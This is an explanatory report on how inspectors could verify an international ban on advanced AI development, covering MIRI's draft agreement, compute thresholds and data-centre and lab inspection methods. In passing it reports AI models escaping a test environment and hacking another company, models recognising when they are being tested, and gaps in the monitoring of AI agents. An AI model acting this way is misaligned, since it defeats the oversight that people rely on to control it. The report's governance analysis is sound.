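# Verifying an International Ban on Advanced AI Development: Inspection Access and the Threat of Retaliation

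## What a ban would forbid, and why it needs inspectors

Under an international ban on advanced AI development, states would promise not to create superintelligence (AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and to stop anyone on their territory from creating it. Most people who want such a ban fear that nobody could control a superintelligence and that it might kill everyone. Some worry more about what a state could do to its rivals with a superintelligence it could control. The United States and China lead the field and distrust each other, so anyone who drafts a ban has to explain how each would know that the other had stopped.

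The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the text as an example, describe many of its numbers as guesses, and concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is still specific enough to show what inspectors would have to check.

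### Training, chips and FLOP

Developers build an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, by training it, which means adjusting the numbers that make it up, called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, which start out close to random. In the first stage, pre-training, software gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further so that the model follows instructions, writes software or solves mathematical problems. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference.

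Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, and the same chips can do either. One arithmetic operation is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. "Compute" usually means the chips and the calculation they perform. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the MIRI draft uses for counting.

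If chips reached half that speed in real use, a single H100 would need about 64 years to perform 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), while a thousand of them would need about 23 days.

Controls usually target chips because they are harder to hide than algorithms or ideas. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and a researcher can carry an idea across a border unnoticed, but a thousand specialised chips fill racks in a building and draw a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on the grounds that AI chips are expensive, that frontier development requires thousands of them, and that the supply chain has few firms.

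### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft prohibits earlier steps, chiefly training runs over a set size. It treats anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what a developer intended.

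| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 1,000 H100s at half speed (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 5.6 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring, and only techniques on an approved list | 5.6 hours to 23 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than 23 days |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Forbidden | More than 2.3 days |

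The upper limit would stop companies from training new models on the scale of some that already exist, though they could keep running the existing ones. By the draft's figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could be fatal. A low limit makes the inspectors' job harder, because they would be looking for a run that a thousand chips could finish in about three weeks, and a state could fit that many chips into a corner of a large data centre.

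A limit on FLOP would also become less effective over time unless research stopped. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and the draft relies on an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, for example, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers could then train it without monitoring. Progress can also be sudden. The draft cites another estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. So the agreement would forbid research that advances general AI or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and partly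 by looking for unfamiliar training methods in monitored runs, which would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

The draft's approach to inference already looks dated. It mostly leaves people free to run existing models, but adds that a ban would have to restrict inference as well once a model can substantially automate AI development. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, said that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, confirming that a data centre was only running models, and not training any, would settle little, and inspectors would also need some idea of what the models were working on.

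An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other members. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that handles the daily work. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site that another party suspects. Taken alone, this provision seems to let either government block an inspection of its own territory. But the draft also relies heavily on each state's own intelligence gathering, which the council could not vote to stop. Other countries would join for security and access to AI, or under pressure. Enforcement would range from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a project. The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a years-long track record of solving the control problem.

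### Ban, pause, slowdown, reporting duty

Public debate often runs these four policies together, though an inspector would need different evidence for each.

Under a ban, inspectors have to establish that nobody is doing the forbidden work at any site. Checking declared data centres is only part of that task, because a violator would probably use an undeclared site.

A pause requires the same evidence as a ban for as long as it lasts. Because everyone expects to start again, each side will also want to know how quickly the others could do so, and whether they are stockpiling chips or preparing a training run for when the pause ends. Two bills before the US Congress combine a pause with a ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above 10²⁵ operations,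 or deploying an unreleased one, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. That limit is ten times higher than MIRI's. The bill would also make superintelligence itself illegal.

A slowdown would still allow training, so finding a large training run would not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to measure how much compute each developer uses over a year, or how fast its models improve. The July letter uses the word "pace", but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for the tools to control the speed of development and does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

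A duty to report training runs does not prohibit any training. Inspectors would only need to check whether the reports are true and whether any are missing. They could do much of this by comparing the reported runs with what a developer's chips could have computed in the same period.

### Why rivals cannot rely on each other's reports

Suppose the United States and China each score the possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The American score comes first in each cell.

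| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint (3) to a race (1). But whatever China does, the United States does better by building. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China builds. The same is true for China, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

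*Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by company employees, likewise says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

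The 4 in the table is open to doubt, though. If superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, as MIRI expects, then cheating gains nothing, and a government that believed this would not be tempted to cheat. The temptation exists only for leaders who think they could control the result, or edge ahead of a rival and stop in time. Replacing the 4 with a 0 produces an assurance game, in which each side is content to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. This is better but still not safe, because a government could break the ban out of fear alone, even if it expected to gain nothing. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the danger of somebody else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

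Self-reporting does not help in either game, because a government that has cheated will file the same clean report as one that has not. According to the draft, this problem would arise with chips if states merely volunteered them for monitoring, because Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding some.

A ban therefore needs verification, the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. Verification has to detect a breakout, which is a secret or open attempt to gain a decisive lead by breaking the ban. Detection achieves little unless somebody responds. Retaliation means any damaging act that a state takes because another broke the ban or blocked inspectors, from resuming its own development to armed attack. The threat of retaliation deters only if it is credible, meaning that its target believes the other side would carry it out if the ban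 were broken or inspectors were blocked.

### Where politics stands in December 2026

No national government has adopted a ban. The two American bills, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, are in committee. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reported that more than 70 members of Parliament have backed a bill to ban superintelligence, and that the British government has answered that this is not the right approach. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban in November, but the ban's author told Indiana Public Media that the city cannot currently enforce it (*Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026).

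The AI companies have moved further than the governments. The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", and that Meta declined to comment. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

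In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a joint slowdown, outside scrutiny and negotiations with China, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. President Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times. His remark bears on the table above because a prisoner's dilemma requires both sides to prefer mutual restraint to a race, and a president who expects to win the race does not have that preference. For now, the first obstacle to a ban is that Washington does not want one. Inspection would become the main difficulty only after that changed.

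Talks with China have continued nonetheless. At a September summit in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would not open up to China because it was at least a year ahead, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.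 Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Beijing's public language has been warmer but just as general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but this does not commit China to any limit on training. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported his remarks, and Rediff quoted its report in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

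The closest thing to outside inspection with a deadline is a voluntary agreement within the United States. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. Beijing would have little reason to believe that American training had stopped on the word of an auditor chosen and paid by an American company.

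## Access to declared data centres

A foreign inspector at a declared data centre has to find out whether all the chips the host reported are there and what they are computing. Both checks are needed because the host could use declared chips for a forbidden training run, or secretly move some elsewhere while the rest do permitted work. Arms inspectors have counted missiles for decades, but establishing what a chip has been computing is a new task, and most of the tools for it are prototypes. We assume for now that the host has agreed to let inspectors in, although states have reasons to refuse, chiefly the fear of losing secrets.

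### Are the chips all there?

The host would first list every AI chip at the site by model, serial number and position, and inspectors would walk the aisles to check the list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such visits could begin immediately. The visits, along with security cameras, would mainly serve to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report adds that inspectors would look for tampering and audit the site's security, much as American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases under the START nuclear treaties.

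A count of the chips starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave, so they would tag the chips and seal the servers. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy, so inspectors would want tags that are hard to forge. They would also make some chips run a short calculation that a dummy could not finish in time. Opening a server breaks its seal, but a capable state might learn to replace the seal. In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware fully tamper-proof against such a state. Cankaya would have inspectors check seals at random, while cameras, sensors and perhaps guards keep a continuous record of who enters and which devices they touch.

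Return visits can be quick if the host cannot predict which chips the inspectors will pick. For example, if a host has swapped 100 of 10,000 chips for dummies, testing 300 at random will find at least one dummy about 95% of the time. If it has swapped 1,000, about 30 tests give about the same chance. The visits have to come at short notice, or the host could put the real chips back.

None of this rules out extra chips behind a false wall. Inspectors would compare the building plans with their own measurements, look for floor space that the plans do not explain, and follow the power cables and cooling pipes. The measurements matter more than the plans, because the host supplies the plans and could falsify them. Electricity use is the best clue. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a kilowatt each. A hidden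 room with 1,000 chips would need about a megawatt of power and enough cooling to remove as much heat. If the site's main meter showed a megawatt more than the declared racks and cooling use, the host would have to explain the difference. A separate cable or generator could power the room without registering on that meter, so inspectors would also need to walk the grounds.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer would show that the chip is nearby. This would spare the host repeated visits and reveal only a rough position. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The physical methods work now, but remote checks will have to wait for better protected chips.

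### What are the chips computing?

Inspectors cannot see what a running chip is computing, but without reading any code they can look for differences between training and inference in the power that chips draw and the data they exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange corrections to the weights, and start again, often about once a second. During inference, chips answer users' requests in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with the number of requests.

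The cheapest approach uses the sensors already inside Nvidia chips, which report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip, and their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training, such as mixing it with inference or making it resemble cryptocurrency mining. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. The larger problem is that the host's own software reads the sensors, so a cheater could replay readings recorded earlier during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs tamper-proof hardware to work against the owner of a data centre.

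In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and scattered the updates among long stretches of inference. A detector trained on the other three disguises caught this one 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights change raised that to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing that disguise, and a real cheater would look for a disguise the rule was not written for. The probe must also sit next to the chip, so a large site would need many probes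 and probably permanent staff.

A meter on the site's main supply would be much less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter, with software that tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without training, or about three a day at a site metered around the clock. The most effective disguise, greatly varying the work in each training step, escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

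In small-scale training, this disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. A state with a big site could absorb that. By the arithmetic used earlier for the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s at half speed would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 4.5 to 8.6 days with the disguise, compared with 2.3 days without it. A more serious gap is that the simulated training run used nine-tenths of the site's AI power. Smaller training jobs ran in the background in both the cheating and the honest scenarios, so a run on a tenth of the chips might pass for one of them. Inspectors could meter each row of racks separately, but nobody has yet tried the method at a real data centre.

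### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data the chips can exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could still carry answers to users, which are short pieces of text, but would be too slow for the corrections that chips exchange in training. Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and the outside link is just fast enough to carry them. Sending one full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion weights would then take about four days, whereas normal training sends one every second or so.

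Scher and Thiergart think limiting the links between groups of chips would need only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access and monitoring but no access to code. Better distributed training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective. The limit also doesn't restrict training within a group. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about 18 days, enough to break the MIRI draft's rule on post-training. They would need about six months to reach 10²⁴. Link limits are therefore useful against large pre-training runs but do little to prevent the smaller runs that the draft also forbids.

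### Checking the records by repeating the work

To establish what a chip did, rather than what it probably did, inspectors need to check records of its work, and the records contain model weights and users' conversations. Cankaya's design deals with this by using hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Anyone with the file can compute it again, but nobody can rebuild the file from the hash or, in practice, find another file with the same one. The procedure would go roughly like this:

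1. Inspectors fit network taps, devices that copy passing data, to the cables connecting a group of servers to the outside. The taps turn all traffic into hashes.
2. Only the hashes go to the inspectorate. The host stores the traffic and notes what each stretch of it was, for example the answer to a particular request.
3. At any later time, the inspectorate picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If the host swaps in cleaner data, the hash will not match.
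4. The data go into a sealed facility at the host's own site, where a computer trusted by the host and another trusted by the inspectorate each repeat the declared calculation.
5. If both computers reproduce the recorded output and find nothing forbidden, the inspectorate learns only that the sample passed.

Neither government has to trust the other's chips, because wherever data leave a device that one side distrusts, an optical splitter gives that side a copy of the signal. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. Checking a random sample of records keeps the work manageable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the site is.

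The taps cover only the outside cables, so they would not directly reveal a secret run whose results stayed in the building. A host could also smuggle the results out. AI calculations do not always repeat exactly, so the re-run has to tolerate small differences, and the host could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The same arithmetic gives about 46 days for 10,000 chips. Software that repeats calculations exactly would close this channel, and Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released some for a leading model.

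A mismatch caused by a hardware fault can look like cheating, so Cankaya thinks the two sides must agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise cheaters will blame hardware faults, and real faults could wreck the agreement.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) proposes a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The host's hardware would produce hashes during normal work, and the host would later bring the matching data to this centre. Programs that both sides accept would then test the data and release only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that the inspectorate could also keep its test content secret, so the host could not prepare. However, the host must take its most sensitive data to a building it does not fully control. Cankaya's on-site facility avoids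 this problem.

Harack also describes a small demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, who ran mutually inspected code on private data from several organisations. Such demonstrations rely on hardware that can keep computations secret. One version, confidential computing, already comes with recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks it is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

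### Security built into chips, or added to them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates chips that securely log their own work as the most transparent option for inspectors and one of the hardest to secure. Chinese inspectors would have to trust the logs of chips designed in America, and American inspectors would have to trust that China had not altered the chips it held. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Insecure chips already in use might need to be replaced.

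Scher and Thiergart favour adding a secure processor beside each existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it can exchange data with. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

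### How much of this works today

| Method | Access inspectors need | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, seals, cameras, return visits | The whole building, at short notice | Works now |
| Search for hidden rooms | Plans, grounds, power and cooling systems | Works now |
| Remote location checks | None once installed | Needs better protected chips |
| Power meters | Supply cables, or each rack | Meters exist, but detection of training is untested at a real site |
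| Limits on links | Network equipment, but no code | Needs minor modifications |
| Taps and re-running | Outside cables, stored data, a sealed facility on site | Pilots |
| Jointly verified data centre | Hashes from the host's hardware, then the data behind them | Needs building |
| Added secure processor | Every server, for fitting | Under two years to design and test, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
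| Security built into chips | Chip designs and supply chain | On sale, but not safe against major states |

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: that training spread across many small sites will be almost as efficient as training at one large site, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. Their proposals are meant to work even if all four prove true. If the effort started immediately, in July 2025, the five years would end in mid-2030.

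According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a review by the hardware firm Amodo found good progress on the algorithms for re-running computing work. But it found that the security of the computers that would do this, the installation of taps and the physical security of sites were not on track, and nobody had begun to test a re-running system by attacking it.

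Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about combining methods. They propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a cheater would have to evade all six. They expect that states could get round the three technical layers until research advances, but that the three that depend on people could start sooner. They aim to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft forbids a run that 1,000 chips could finish in 23 days, so a system could meet that aim and still miss violations of the ban.

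Scher and Thiergart claim more generally that greater physical access can often make up for the shortage of technology. They are clearly right about counting chips. For checking what chips compute, access helps inspectors to install meters and guard taps, but adding inspectors does not let them see what a chip is calculating. Physical access does let inspectors make sure that a chip is off. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight proposed agreements, treat this as the fallback. Where inspectors cannot tell what hardware is doing, the host powers it down and they confirm that it stays off. So a state in a hurry could verify a ban with today's tools if it were willing to give up the use of many chips. It would give up much more under such an agreement than under the MIRI draft, which lets people keep running existing models.

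*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, suggests that interest in verification now extends to both countries. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which seem to correspond to inspection visits, checkable records of computation, and monitoring equipment in the data centre. Shih, Song and colleagues regard the three as complementary and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. The Chinese co-authors matter because Cankaya, reporting on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, found essentially no community in mainland China working on AI treaty verification.

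The 2026 trials are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the company is building to re-run work on a rack of H200s with network taps. Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The institute's team is planning attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be made public even if the defences fail. Lucid says that the system is not treaty-grade and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

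### A day at a site with 10,000 chips

Suppose a host declares 10,000 H100s, all for inference, and a team of inspectors arrives at short notice. Earlier teams have installed seals, cameras, power meters and taps. The figures are illustrative and again assume that chips run at half speed.

The team first checks the claim that all the chips are present. It draws 300 serial numbers at random, inspects the seals and makes each chip run a test calculation. If all 300 pass and the camera footage has no gaps, the team can treat the claim as true for practical purposes.

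The team then checks the claim that the site has no other chips by measuring the building, following the cables and comparing the main meter with the total for the racks and cooling. A thousand hidden chips would add about a tenth to a 10-megawatt load, which is hard to miss. Fifty might escape notice, but they would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁴ operations and 47 days to perform 10²³.

The claim that no forbidden training has taken place is much harder to verify. The team needs records of all computation since the last visit, because the whole site could complete a forbidden post-training run in under six hours and observing the chips during the visit would probably miss it. In a year the site can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would use 0.6% of that capacity. If each record covers an equal amount of computation, re-running about 470 randomly chosen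 records would have a 95% chance of catching a false one. For a post-training run of 10²³ operations, the team would need to re-run about 4,700.

Sampling tests only the records that exist, so the team must also show that the records cover all the work the chips did. It could estimate the total work from the chips' electricity use. Lucid's trial aims for an error of at most 10% in such estimates. At this site, a 10% error could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough for a forbidden pre-training run every 23 days. The team would need a far more accurate estimate, or taps on the cables between the servers as well. With the tools available in December 2026, it could not certify that the records are complete, and would have to leave the claim unverified or ask the host to switch chips off.

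Even proof that a data centre runs only inference would not show whether its models were doing forbidden research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more ability from computation during use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checking what the inference is for would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster, because inference needs relatively few chips. Software in the sealed facility could search sampled conversations for signs of forbidden work. But a question about how to make a calculation faster could come from an engineer trying to save electricity or from someone designing a new training method, and inspectors would need to know what the people asking were trying to build to tell which.

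## Access to laboratories, records and researchers

Inspectors with full access may enter any relevant place, read records, examine hardware and question staff. The surest way to find out what researchers are trying to build is to read their notes and code and ask them about it, which inspectors limited to examining hardware cannot do.

### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 commentary from AI Frontiers, describes full access to an AI company, which it calls "whole-lab inspection". The United States and China would post inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, examine equipment by hand and question employees about their work. They could also read the company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips had been running, but not change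 them. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security does, but could not operate anything.

If power meters showed that a thousand chips had trained a model for a day, inspectors could estimate the size of the run from the hardware and repeat part of it to check the host's description of the calculation. With full access, they could also read an engineer's message proposing the run, look up the code change that the run tested, and ask the engineer what the result was for.

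AI Frontiers discusses inspections under a slowdown, in which the companies would keep developing AI within limits. Inspectors would, for example, identify the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were advancing AI capabilities, or enforce a limit on how long AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) may work alone. Inspecting the companies would be simpler under a ban, since nobody there should be doing frontier research. But many researchers would have left for other employers, so inspectors at the companies would learn less about what those researchers were doing.

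### Why hardware checks are not enough for research

Researchers often need very little hardware to invent a better training method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 improvements used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments took. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half used less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s at half speed could perform in three days. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents and training runs of up to 10²² FLOP unmonitored. Much of this work could therefore take place on equipment that inspectors would never see. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which a single H100 at half speed could perform in less than a day.

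Nine of the 36 improvements took hardly any computation because they only rearranged existing arithmetic to run more efficiently. Some of the nine needed many chips at once, but only for a short test, which might look like ordinary work on a power meter. An inspector who could read the code would be much more likely to notice these improvements.

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, counted only the published experiments, so failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would add to the totals. The requirements are also rising. If the trend continued, developing a typical improvement in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ operations and a thousand H100s, which hardware checks would have some chance of detecting. But researchers under a ban would presumably learn to use less computing power.

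Supporters of an agreement disagree about how much access a ban requires. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is part of a scenario whose main proposal, Plan A, is a US–Chinese deal to slow AI down. It argues that compute declarations and physical inspections could enforce a ban on compute-intensive research without giving inspectors access to anyone's algorithms. This is plausible for large experiments, which a secret team would eventually need. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, another contributor to the MIRI draft, cites people in the industry who say that many ideas work in small tests and then fail in large ones. But a secret team could delay its large tests until its government was ready to break the ban openly, and by then the team might need far less compute than other states expected.

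### How the MIRI draft would check on researchers

Besides research that advances general AI, the draft would restrict work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over unmonitored sites. An international office would class each kind of work as either controlled, which means that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues think that governments could keep track of the people involved because so few have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They give these rough figures:

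| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, such as bullying or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, but few people would reveal their government's secret project with one of its officials in the room. Better lie detection might help, and Scher suggests funding research into it, but scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening.

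Governments would also keep track of where these people work. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. The United States and China would station permanent auditors at organisations whose permitted work looks much like forbidden work. American regulators have had resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

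The draft would protect whistleblowers who are employees, contractors, officials or suppliers, as well as relatives who might suffer for the disclosure. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting a violation, they could report anonymously, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum. Punishing a whistleblower would itself break the international agreement. Scher would add financial rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. When the violator is the state, asylum matters more than legal protection because a government already breaking the ban will not hesitate to break its rules on whistleblowers too, but asylum only helps people who can get out of the country.

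Finally, inspectors would compare the code of any monitored training run with the draft's list of approved methods, so they would not have to judge whether a new method was dangerous. Scher considers such reviews especially valuable because a secret team with a few chips would want to use a large declared data centre for its final training run, and the review would make that difficult. A team with its own large secret data centre would avoid the review.

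Making frontier research a crime would reduce it even without inspectors. Scher informally guesses that the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Companies and universities would probably obey the law, but a government running a secret project would exempt the people who worked on it.

### Would the records be complete and true?

AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would need no new technology because AI companies already log nearly everything. According to the commentary, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation, and they constantly save records of their experiments and the jobs run on their chips. But the companies built these systems for their own use and had little reason to deceive themselves. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in the system a leading company had been using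 to monitor its own AI agents. A government that wanted to cheat could create such gaps on purpose.

A company could also keep a second set of records. The easiest way would be to run the secret project on separate computers and accounts, so that nothing in the company's usual logs would be false. Hiding a project inside the company would be harder because the messages, code, chip records and electricity use would all have to agree, although AI can now easily write convincing fake messages. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would make past entries hard to change, but the company could still leave something out or enter a false record in the first place.

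Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans with the inspectors before starting. An unregistered experiment would then be a violation whatever its purpose, and the researchers could hardly call it a misunderstanding. Scher's other suggestion is that inspectors test new models for improvements that the records do not explain. This would be difficult because some models now recognise when someone is testing them, and nobody can predict well how capable a model should be from the compute and data used to train it.

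A state could also cheat by moving researchers elsewhere. If 50 of the few hundred most important researchers vanished from their jobs, the checks on employment would probably reveal it. Cover jobs would be harder to spot, because the draft allows AI research for medicine and robotics, and someone on the payroll of a medical project could spend most of the week on banned work. If the ban lasted for decades, the state could also train new researchers unknown to foreign inspectors.

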